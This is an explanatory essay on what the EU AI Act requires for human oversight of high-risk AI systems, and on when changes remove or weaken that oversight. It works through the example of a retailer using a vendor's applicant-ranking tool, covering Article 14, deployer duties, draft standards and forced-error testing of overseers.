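# Human oversight of high-risk AI systems: what counts as removing or materially modifying it

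## High-risk AI systems and who is responsible for them

The Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called the AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. The Act sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, such as detecting employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. It requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes. Most other AI systems carry no obligations. The Commission put their share at about 85% when it prepared its proposal, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act. High-risk AI systems rank just below the banned practices. Companies may sell and use them only if the systems meet a list of requirements. One of these is human oversight, which under the Commission's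 online text of *Article 14* means roughly that people can understand the system, override it and stop it.

For high-risk systems, the Act uses the method of EU product-safety law, the law behind the CE mark on toys and lifts. The maker decides what the product is for, checks it against the legal requirements for that use, declares that it conforms, and releases it. After release, the maker must keep collecting users' experiences with the product and correct any problems. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes risk management as continuing throughout the system's life, while the technical documentation must exist before release.

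The assessment covers one system, for one purpose, under stated conditions, and later changes are legally judged against what it covered. The legal significance of a change to human oversight therefore depends first on what the maker documented about oversight before releasing the system.

### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can become high-risk by two routes. The first is through Annex I of the Act, which lists EU product laws. It covers an AI system that is a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment for health or safety reasons. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives two examples from the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026: software that times the closing of lift doors, and software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance.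 The maker of the gas software may describe it as an efficiency feature, but a failure could cause carbon monoxide poisoning or an explosion. The July 2026 amendments provide that software serving only convenience or performance is not a safety component. They kept the test of dangerous failure, so the gas software should still count as one. The amendments also moved machinery out of the group that the Act regulates directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

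The second route to high-risk classification is Annex III, which lists uses in eight sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. These uses need not involve a physical product. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) identifies sifting CVs as a high-risk purpose.

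An Annex III system is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. However, an Annex III system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, according to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Software that scores job applicants on their personal data very likely counts as profiling.

The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose or area of use. The guidelines treat oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so having it does not exempt a system from the category. Removing the person also leaves the classification unchanged, but it raises doubt about whether the system still complies.

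### Provider and deployer

Suppose a retailer uses a software vendor's system to rank applications for jobs in its shops and warehouses. The system scores each application and marks the lowest-scoring ones for rejection. A recruiter must look at each marked application and confirm the result before a rejection goes out, and may overrule the ranking. The vendor built this confirmation step into the software and says in its instructions that the retailer should assign the task to trained recruiters who have the authority to disagree with the system.

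The vendor is the provider. The European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark, whether or not for payment. If the retailer had commissioned the system from a contractor and run it under its own name, the retailer would have been the provider, even though the contractor wrote the code.

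As things stand, the retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. The recruiter is an overseer, a person the deployer assigns to carry out human oversight. The legal duties stay with the two companies, not the recruiter.

Most of those duties fall on the provider, and most come early. The provider must assess and reduce the risks of the particular system, write detailed technical documentation, take the system through its conformity assessment, declare that it conforms, affix the CE mark and register it in an EU database. Data Protection Report warns that providers are expected under the rules to do this work alongside development, and that reconstructing the file afterwards is harder.

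The European Commission's online text of *Article 26* requires the retailer, as deployer, to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The retailer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Because the system helps make decisions about people, the retailer must tell applicants that it uses the system. If the retailer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend use. It must also report any serious incident immediately. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights as well as physical injury, so a ranking that led to unlawful discrimination against older applicants could qualify.

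Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and activities when it puts the provider's oversight measures into practice. The retailer can decide which recruiters do the confirming, from which office and on which days, but it cannot drop the confirming, because the freedom is for carrying out the measures the vendor indicated. The line is much less clear for many ordinary management decisions, such as setting workloads and targets.

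Control over oversight is split between the vendor, which controls the software and instructions, and the retailer, which controls the people and their time. Either company can undo the recruiter's check without the other's agreement, and sometimes without the other's knowledge. A deployer, such as the retailer, that makes certain changes to a system also takes on the provider's legal obligations for it.

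### What the assessment fixes

Three definitions in Article 3 determine what a later change has to match. One is the intended purpose, which is the use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions for use, technical documentation, and promotional and sales material establish that purpose. If a vendor's manual describes a recruiter confirming every rejection but its brochure advertises hiring without human effort, an authority could hold either description against the vendor.

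The instructions for use are the information the provider gives the deployer, especially about the system's intended purpose and proper use. The retailer learns the vendor's assumptions about the recruiter mainly from these instructions. If the vendor assumes in its risk analysis that the recruiter has time to read each application, but the instructions mention only a button, the retailer has no way of knowing what the button is for.

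A conformity assessment demonstrates that a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements. The European Commission's online text of *Article 43* prescribes internal control, in which the provider checks its own system and documentation, for points 2 to 8 of Annex III. These points cover every area on the list except biometrics. Biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that the authorities have approved for such work. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other areas, but it must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies.

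Employment is point 4, so the vendor assesses itself. The baseline for judging a later change is therefore the vendor's own record of what oversight was supposed to achieve, which no outsider need have read before release. A vendor who wants room for later changes has some reason to keep that record vague about the recruiter. The technical documentation must be good enough for an authority to assess compliance from it, which limits the vagueness, but only once an authority asks.

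### When the rules apply

None of these duties binds the vendor or the retailer yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 to Annex I systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. The Parliament and the Council adopted it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. The rules on classification, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended article that the company checked against the EU's consolidated text, gives the same dates.

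According to the regulation, the delay came about because standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that more than 110 EU-based businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause.

For systems already in use, the amended Article 111 matters more than the general application dates. If a provider placed a system on the market before the high-risk rules apply, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. For a hiring system, the cut-off is most naturally read as 2 December 2027. If one unit was lawfully sold before then, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Some official pages, including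 that of AKOS, still show the old cut-off of 2 August 2026.

Suppose the vendor sold the ranking system in 2026 and removes the confirmation step in 2028. If that removal counts as a significant change in design, it will bring the system under the high-risk rules for the first time. The vendor will then need a full conformity assessment, because it has no earlier one to update. A retailer that only reassigns its recruiters has not obviously changed the system's design.

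### What standards and guidelines do

The Act's requirements are broad, and two kinds of document fill them in. They differ in legal force.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standardisation bodies, here CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. Once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers may comply in other ways, but they must then demonstrate compliance themselves. For biometric systems, a provider that does not apply the standards in full must also have a notified body assess conformity.

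Providers cannot yet rely on a draft standard for a presumption of conformity, though it can show what specialists think good oversight looks like. In May 2026, according to Data Protection Report, three of the standards had reached public enquiry, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, and most of the others were still in preparation.

Commission guidelines explain how the Commission reads the Act. They do not bind anyone outside the Commission, but they carry considerable weight in practice. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that the national authorities that police the market are expected to follow the Commission's reading. Under the Act, member states must also take the Commission's guidelines on its implementation into account when they lay down and enforce penalties.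 A company may depart from a guideline, but would be wise to record its reasons.

The draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026, more than three months late, cover classification. They help establish that the hiring system is high-risk, but were not meant to determine how much of the recruiter's work the retailer may take away. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reported that the Commission intended to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Separate guidelines are to cover the requirements for high-risk systems, including oversight, and the duties of deployers.

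### When the recruiter's role changes

Suppose that a year after release the retailer finds the confirmation step too slow. The vendor might send an update that issues rejections automatically unless a recruiter objects within a day. The retailer might instead keep the confirmation step but double the number of applications each recruiter handles, or tell recruiters to look at one rejection in twenty and confirm the rest in bulk. Each of these changes would alter the recruiter's role.

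The AI Act defines the term "substantial modification", which covers certain unplanned changes to an AI system after release, but the definition does not mention human oversight. The Act has no category for a "material modification" of human oversight, and Article 3 does not define the term. The 2026 amendments use the words "material change", but for the facts behind a binding commitment that a company has given to a regulator.

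Three questions can stand in for the missing category. Is oversight gone, so that nobody can in practice still do what the recruiter did? If it remains, is it appreciably weaker at controlling the risks it was there to control? Does the law require a new conformity assessment? The first two are questions of fact about people, time and software, but their answers alone do not settle the third, which is a question of law. For example, a retailer that moves its recruiters to other work may end oversight without anyone changing the system, and the obvious breach is then of the retailer's own duties under Article 26. A vendor that redesigns the confirmation screen may improve the recruiter's check and still have to ask whether the system is the one it assessed.

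## What the AI Act means by human oversight

Anyone judging whether a change has removed or weakened human oversight needs to know what oversight the law required before the change. The main provision is Article 14 of the AI Act, which has five paragraphs. The July 2026 amendments did not change it. Article 14 binds providers, while Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers. The instructions for use link the two sets of duties.

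### Design, aim and proportion

Paragraph 1, in the European Commission's online text, requires providers to design and develop a high-risk system so that natural persons can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The design includes suitable interface tools, such as the screen on which the recruiter sees a marked application. Natural persons are individual human beings, so the hiring vendor could not satisfy the paragraph with a second AI model that checks the first. Krzysztof Wojdyło, of the Polish law firm Wardyński & Partners, argues in *Human oversight of AI systems* (In Principle) that machines can still give an overseer the relevant information, as long as a person remains aware of what the system is doing.

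Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. For the hiring system, the main risk is to a fundamental right, since a biased ranking could shut out older applicants or women. The paragraph covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, and misuse need not be malicious. If the vendor's instructions require recruiters to read each application, a tired recruiter who confirms fifty rejections without reading the applications is arguably misusing the system in a way that the vendor could foresee and should have accounted for in the design.

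Under the same paragraph, oversight matters in particular for risks that persist after the provider has met the other high-risk requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. A vendor that knows its training data undervalues part-time work has to address the data and cannot leave the recruiter to correct the scores by hand. The recruiter's task also depends on the rest of the system. If an update makes the ranking less accurate, the recruiter has more errors to catch at the confirmation step, even though the step itself hasn't changed.

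Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. A tool that ranks applications for a recruiter who will read them all needs less oversight than one that sends rejections itself. The same ranking may need closer checking in a mass recruitment drive than for a single vacancy, because one faulty rule can exclude thousands of people.

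Providers can build oversight measures into the system before release, where technically feasible, such as the block on unconfirmed rejections. They can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as giving the task to trained recruiters. In both cases, the provider must identify the measure before release. If the retailer's head of personnel decides on her own to review a sample of rejections each month, the vendor cannot count that review towards Article 14.

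Read literally, paragraph 3 lets a vendor rely on the deployer's measures alone. That is difficult under paragraph 1, which requires the design itself to allow effective oversight. If a recruiter's screen shows only a score, instructions in a manual do little to help the recruiter oversee the system.

The Act's recitals explain its reasons but do not bind on their own. Recital 73, as In Principle reports it, describes built-in constraints that the system cannot override, and mechanisms that help overseers decide whether, when and how to intervene. For example, the hiring system might be unable to send a rejection that a recruiter has put on hold, and might flag applications whose format it reads badly. The recital qualifies both the constraints and the mechanisms with "where appropriate", and Wojdyło infers that lawmakers did not mean to require them of every provider.

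### The five abilities

Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the things in the table below. The right-hand column shows what each might look like for the recruiter.

| Point | What the overseer can do | In the hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance | The recruiter knows that the ranking handles foreign qualifications poorly, and notices when it starts to mark nearly everyone from one town |
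| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output | The recruiter knows how easily a low score colours the reading of an application, and reads the application first |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that a score of 40 compares an applicant with others for this job and is not a 40% chance of success |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter can send a marked applicant to interview, or handle an unusual vacancy without the ranking |
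| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | The recruiter can pause the ranking, and unsent rejections then stay unsent |

One person may not be able to do everything in point (a). A recruiter who sees one application at a time can spot a bad result, but would be unlikely to notice that the share of women among the marked applications had risen from 40% to 60%, so someone has to look at totals. An expert group set up by the Commission had already separated these roles in its 2019 ethics guidelines. With a "human in the loop", a process cannot finish without a person's active decision. A "human on the loop" monitors a process that runs by itself, and a "human in command" controls whether and how an organisation uses the system. The confirmation step puts the recruiter in the loop, while a manager who follows the totals and can suspend the software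 is in command. Wojdyło finds that the Act requires a person in the loop only in special cases. In other cases, he regards a person in command, together with someone monitoring the system's work, as the standard.

Point (b) is an odd item in the list because awareness gives nobody any power over the system. A one-line warning on the recruiter's screen might satisfy the wording. But Article 14 singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, as the hiring system does. A vendor that stopped at a warning would be doing the minimum about a risk that lawmakers specifically named.

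The power to override concerns single cases, unlike the power to stop the whole system, and has proved harder to interpret. If the ability to disregard, override or reverse an output were a separate requirement, the Act would in effect ban systems whose outputs nobody can undo, including some medical devices and systems in critical infrastructure. Wojdyło therefore reads point (d) as a set of alternatives. On his reading, if an output is irreversible, a person must see each case before the output takes effect and be able to decide not to use the system for that case. His example is software that watches several thousand students during an exam and removes those it catches cheating. Removed students lose the chance to sit the exam, so an overseer needs to see every removal beforehand, with enough time to look into it. If people can undo an output, he thinks it may be enough to review results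 afterwards, or even to review only those that someone challenges, though he also recommends periodic tests of other results.

A rejected job application falls in between. The retailer can contact the applicant again while the job is open, but this does little good once someone else has started work. Applicants also seldom know enough about a ranking to challenge it. On Wojdyło's reading, Article 14 probably requires a check before rejection where vacancies fill quickly, and might permit later review where they stay open for months. The confirmation step may therefore exceed the legal minimum, but the retailer must still carry it out because the vendor put it in the instructions.

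### Two people for biometric identification

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces from a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act or decide on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate. In those areas a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception may remove the second check where a mistake could do the most harm. The rest of Article 14 still applies there.

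No such rule exists for hiring, where one recruiter is enough. The paragraph still helps in interpreting paragraphs 1 to 4 because, unlike them, it explicitly makes a human decision a precondition for action.

### How the duty reaches the deployer

Article 26(1) requires deployers, such as the retailer, to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions, and Article 13(3)(d) requires those instructions to set out the oversight measures. Article 14 itself places no duties on the retailer. If the vendor's instructions say that a recruiter must read each marked application before confirming, that reading becomes part of the retailer's legal duty, but if they describe only a button, the duty requires much less.

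Article 26(2) also requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, but it does not specify what these mean for a given system. For the recruiter, competence might mean experience in judging applications for shop and warehouse work, along with the adequate level of AI literacy mentioned in recital 91. Training would cover this ranking and its known faults. Authority would let the recruiter send a marked applicant to interview without asking a manager. Support is the vaguest of the four and probably includes working time, since Article 26(2) does not mention time.

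The Act never directly orders deployers to oversee their high-risk systems. Wojdyło calls this an essential defect and sets out how a deployer could use it to argue that it has no such duty. The deployer could argue that Article 26(2) only settles who oversees a system if anyone does, and that Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities. It could add that lawmakers would hardly have needed to require human verification for biometric systems if every deployer already had to oversee its system.

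He rejects the argument, and he seems right to. Deployers must follow the instructions, and the instructions must contain the oversight measures, so the two articles together create a duty of oversight. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to decide only how they carry out the provider's measures. Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess how their use of a system affects fundamental rights and to describe in that assessment how they carry out oversight, which would be a strange requirement if oversight were optional.

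The argument is weakest where a vendor's instructions omit oversight. The vendor is then in breach of Article 13, but the retailer's only guidance is Article 26(2), which Wojdyło reads as a duty to put oversight in place. It remains uncertain what the retailer's recruiters would have to do without any measures from the vendor to carry out.

### Whether oversight has to work

Suppose each recruiter has to confirm 1,200 marked applications in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 seconds. Every recruiter has a working override button, but hardly anyone uses it. Paragraph 1 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. Lawyers can read that word as requiring that the oversight actually works, or only that people have the opportunity to oversee.

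Much of the wording supports reading human oversight as an opportunity that providers must create. Paragraph 1 is about how people "can" oversee a system, paragraph 2 about what oversight "shall aim" to do, and paragraph 4 about what the provider enables overseers to do. A provider controls screens and manuals but not the attention of another company's staff, and it must complete its assessment before any customer has put the system to real use. Paragraph 4(b) treats over-reliance as a tendency for overseers to be aware of, which suggests that lawmakers expected some of it to remain. Wojdyło notes that providers must make oversight possible, but that the Act does not expressly require them to build systems that cannot run without it.

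The argument that the Act requires oversight to achieve a result starts with the word "effectively" in paragraph 1, which would add nothing if a button were enough. Paragraph 2 says that oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks. Paragraph 3 requires measures commensurate with those risks, and judging whether they are commensurate requires some idea of how much they reduce the risks. Recital 66 describes the high-risk requirements, including oversight, as necessary to mitigate risks effectively. According to Wojdyło, the overseer needs enough awareness of the system to make the oversight real rather than illusory.

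The most defensible reading of the Act is that the provider must make it possible for ordinary trained recruiters, working under the conditions in the instructions, to find and correct a worthwhile share of the errors. The text does not support requiring a guarantee that recruiters will catch every wrongful rejection, but an opportunity that nobody could use in practice is hard to call effective. The provider can test whether recruiters are able to find errors before release by planting known ones among sample applications and counting how many they catch.

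On this reading, a year without an override needs an explanation but does not prove a breach, since the ranking may have been right every time. Who is responsible for the 24-second pace would depend on the vendor's instructions. If they allowed for that pace, the design is probably at fault. If they specified five minutes for each application, the retailer is not following them.

### Whether an ability may be missing

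The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" in paragraph 4 might allow a provider to leave out one of the five abilities. Paragraph 3 already adjusts the strength of oversight to the risks, so this phrase arguably has to have a further effect. The list also has neither "and" nor "or" before its last item, which leaves room for providers to select from it. Some systems fit the list badly, such as software that runs critical infrastructure or sorts alarm calls, which can produce outputs that can't be reversed. Wojdyło accepts that the nature of a system can change the means of oversight. For instance, if a system's effects are easy to undo, the provider might not need to offer a way to avoid using it in a particular case.

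The argument against this is that the abilities depend on one another. A recruiter has to understand a score to judge whether to overrule it, but that understanding can't change the outcome unless the recruiter also has the power to overrule. Proportionality can also determine how much of each ability an overseer gets, so the qualifier still has an effect even if no ability can be removed entirely. Wojdyło warns providers not to use appropriateness as an excuse for dropping measures. He would have them change a system's architecture to comply with the rule, even if that makes the system slower. However far a provider adapts the measures, he would still require actual human oversight, the ability to halt the system, and the possibility of preventing or reversing unwanted effects.

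That minimum is sensible, and it implies a workable test. A provider may leave out a particular means of oversight if another serves the same purpose, and its risk assessment should show that it does. Expense alone is a poor reason to leave one out, because paragraph 3 bases proportionality on risk, autonomy and context, not on the provider's costs. Ordinary hiring software has little need for this exception. A vendor would struggle to justify deleting the override button as proportionate, though it might reasonably offer a simpler explanation of the scores if the ranking uses only a few plain criteria.

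These are readings of the text, without case law behind them, since the rules do not apply yet.

### What the Commission has said

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) come closest to an official view, although they deal with which systems are high-risk rather than what good oversight is. Their basic position is that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

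Under the draft, human involvement can affect whether a system is classified as high-risk in only one limited way. A provider can exempt an Annex III system that does no profiling by showing that it meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares an assessment. For example, if recruiters complete their own assessment before the software processes it, that can help show that the software only refines their work. But a provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring human involvement.

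The hiring system would fail on other grounds too. The European Commission does not regard scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task. It also considers that a system that makes a specific recommendation on a case plays a decisive role in the decision, and so does more than prepare it. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), an article for employers, also lists automated candidate ranking among typical high-risk tools.

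A change in the human role can matter more for an exempt system. Suppose the vendor also sells a tool that checks recruiters' past decisions for inconsistencies and does not profile anyone. The tool may qualify for the exemption. If the vendor redesigns it to overturn those decisions without human review, it loses the exemption and the high-risk requirements apply.

For such tools, the European Commission says "proper" human review should be meaningful and comprehensive, and the reviewer should consider the tool's result together with the various elements of the original assessment. The tool should flag a discrepancy and also give information about it. These remarks interpret Article 6, on classification, so a company cannot treat them as guidance on Article 14. But they suggest that the Commission would be unlikely to accept human oversight in which the reviewer gets only a score and a button.

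The Commission planned to produce guidance on Article 14 during 2026. *Article 96* obliges it to develop guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, and on Article 26. In a notice of 30 January 2026, *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act*, the Commission promised guidance on a broad range of practical issues during the year. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a repost of the announcement, lists guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers. Neither set appears to have been published by early December 2026.

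The closest document since then is a draft template for the Article 27 assessment, on which the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Deployers who have to make the assessment must update it when one of its elements changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. A change in how they carry out oversight would be a reason to update it. The duty falls mainly on public bodies and on companies that provide public services, so it probably doesn't apply to an ordinary retailer.

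Technical standards are not much further along. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest are still in development, so companies that want more detail on oversight than Article 14 gives have to work from drafts.

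## The parts of an oversight mechanism

Among those drafts, prEN 18229-3, the human oversight part of a planned European standard on trustworthy AI, deals most directly with Article 14. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body, the draft came out in Germany on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. DIN sells the full text from about €105, and only the contents list is free. The list shows the subjects the draft covers but not its proposed requirements, and the clauses may still change.

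Some older guidance cites Part 1 of the standard as the part on human oversight. In February 2026, VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems*, an article from a German engineering association, still described Part 1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. Part 1 now covers only logging, according to iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, an online catalogue entry. Part 3 is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British notice of the draft. In the hiring example, that organisation is the vendor, so the standard would affect the retailer mostly through the vendor's instructions.

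### Subjects in the draft standards

The DIN contents list has three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the ordinary sense of these terms, a manager who rereads last month's rejections is doing a retrospective review. A recruiter who steps in when the software reports an unreadable CV is making an alert-triggered intervention, and someone who watches the ranking as it runs is monitoring continuously.

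The confirmation step does not obviously fit any of these categories, because a person must confirm every rejection, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Only the headings on remote biometric identification expressly mention blocking unreviewed outputs, though the clauses under other headings may well cover prior approval. A vendor that replaces approval before a rejection with review afterwards should not treat the change as minor just because the draft has a heading for retrospective review.

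The part on risk management covers time and workload under "reaction timeframe" and "overload and conflict", alongside headings on identifying risk scenarios and selecting measures. Presumably a provider would start from a particular way the system could cause harm, then work out how long a person has to prevent it and whether that person can keep up. For a wrongful rejection, the time runs from when the software marks the application until the rejection goes out, or until someone else has the job if the retailer is willing to reopen cases. Another heading covers real-time intervention that is technically infeasible, so the drafters evidently expect some systems to be too fast for a person. A heading on reviewing oversight assignments suggests that naming an overseer once is not enough.

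The list includes the heading "limitations on residual risk" for measures that the deployer carries out. This may mean that the standard will limit how much risk a provider can leave to deployers.

The draft has a separate clause for each of four intervention functions: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. Article 14(4) puts disregarding, overriding and reversing in a single point. Separating them is useful because a change can remove one function and leave the others. In ordinary language, a recruiter disregards the ranking by deciding without the score, overrides it by sending a marked applicant to interview, and reverses it by withdrawing a rejection already sent. If an update makes the system send rejections immediately, the recruiter can still reverse a rejection but can no longer override it before it goes out.

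A safe state is easy to picture for a robot arm, which can stop moving. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, lists defining a safe state as a challenge for software that matches applicants to jobs. If a recruiter pauses the ranking, no rejections go out, but applicants on hold can lose the job if the retailer keeps interviewing those it favoured. A safe pause would probably also have to stop the retailer from filling the vacancy.

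ISO, the international standards body, is preparing separate guidance, numbered ISO/IEC 42105. The draft was open for comment in Germany until 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). ISO's English catalogue entry, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, lists the guidance as under publication, but its French entry still shows a final draft at the approval stage, so it is safest to treat it as nearly finished. The guidance covers all types of organisation and the whole life of a system, so it may suit a retailer better than Part 3 of the European draft. Unlike a harmonised standard, it would not bring a presumption of conformity.

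### Testing whether overseers notice errors

DIN's contents list has separate entries for awareness of automation bias and testing for it. As one such test, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) suggests that providers build a "forced error" mode into their systems, in a non-binding guide to human oversight last revised on 10 December 2025. This mode makes the system produce some wrong outputs, and the deployer checks whether its staff notice them. The deployer runs the exercise before the system goes live and can repeat it as training.

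In one of AESIA's examples, software proposes doses for an insulin pump. In the exercise, it proposes an unsuitable dose from abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. In the other example, software proposes how much public aid a family should receive. The planted error is an amount that doesn't match the family's income and needs, and the official has to reject it and give the correct range.

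AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because a planted mistake in live use could cause a real one. That is clearly right for insulin, but staff who know they are in a test may be more alert than usual. Live tests may be more acceptable in hiring. A vendor could plant a fictitious applicant with good qualifications and a low score, and nobody would be harmed if a recruiter confirmed the rejection. The vendor would still need to keep the fictitious applicant out of the real ranking so that it didn't affect other applicants' positions.

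Overseers' knowledge can also go out of date. AESIA advises paying special attention to training and procedures when a new version of the data or model arrives. A recruiter who learned last year that the ranking undervalues foreign qualifications may keep looking for that fault after the vendor has fixed it, and miss a new one.

### When the person acts

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's place in a process, but people use them differently. For the Commission's expert group, a person on the loop monitors a process that runs by itself. AESIA uses the term for someone who examines fully automated actions afterwards and can reverse them. In a vendor's documentation, "human on the loop" could therefore mean a recruiter who can stop a rejection or one who reviews it the following month.

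AESIA does not particularly recommend reviewing the actions of high-risk systems afterwards, because harm to fundamental rights can be hard to undo. It usually recommends having a person validate each action, even when there are many. Wojdyło's reading is less strict: the Act requires a person in the loop only in special cases. AESIA lets the deployer choose the level of autonomy, but Article 26 limits the choice to levels that the vendor's instructions allow.

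Both of AESIA's examples have a person in the loop. An official checks each proposed amount of aid, and a doctor validates each insulin dose before the patient takes it. Checking aid awards one by one is feasible because the decision can wait, but checking every insulin dose is harder. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) describes pumps that adjust background insulin automatically, often while the patient is asleep. Such a pump could not do its job if a doctor had to approve every adjustment. Instead, the patient, or sometimes a parent, watches glucose trends, responds to alarms and can suspend the automation. Clinicians study the data later and adjust the settings.

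AESIA's examples are teaching aids, not specifications. The doctor in its insulin pump example can be in the loop only because the hypothetical system works slowly. If a manufacturer turned that system into one of the automatic pumps, it would have to replace almost the entire oversight mechanism, even though the product would still be an insulin pump.

### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control. It uses "control" for operational measures that people take before or while a system runs to prevent failures. It uses "oversight" for management, governance and review after the event, which serve to detect failures, repair the damage, or give people reasons to avoid future failures. Oversight can also prevent harm, but only if someone can exercise control once a problem is detected.

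In these terms, the recruiter who confirms rejections exercises control, and the manager who studies the totals each month provides oversight. Most of what Article 14 calls human oversight, including overriding an output and stopping the system, would count as control. ISO combines the two, defining human oversight as human control and monitoring of AI systems.

The classification also depends on where someone draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human quality inspector. A company can say the inspector oversees the line from outside, or treat the line and inspector as one system with a human in the loop. The inspector does the same work in both descriptions, so relabelling alone doesn't change the oversight. Moving the inspection to after delivery would change it substantially, even if the company kept the job title.

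The Act's concept of oversight is narrower than some everyday uses of the word. In Langer and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes that people can also serve the aims of oversight by examining an output after someone has contested it. Articles 14 and 26 cover only oversight that takes place while the system is in use, by someone who is able to intervene. A retailer that replaced the confirmation step with an appeals desk for rejected applicants would still have people checking the software, but not in the way the vendor's instructions describe.

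### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the most useful account of what makes oversight work. They assume that oversight mainly serves to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Overseers lack it if their only options are what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an action that the workplace ignores by default. A recruiter's override is a pseudo-option if managers routinely restore the software's result.

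Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation. The overseer must understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what effect each would have. This knowledge need not be complete. For example, a recruiter doesn't have to know how the ranking system calculates a score, but does need to know which kinds of application it tends to misjudge.

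Self-control means that the overseer can choose any of the available actions and carry it through. Exhaustion or boredom can take this ability away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's attention wanders.

An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risks while giving suitable weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other three conditions and still overturn good results for applicants of colour.

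Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also Sterz and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility. So a retailer that takes away its recruiters' time or authority weakens its grounds for blaming them when something goes wrong. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment that seems consistent with this, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash. Sterz and colleagues warn against equating moral responsibility with legal responsibility.

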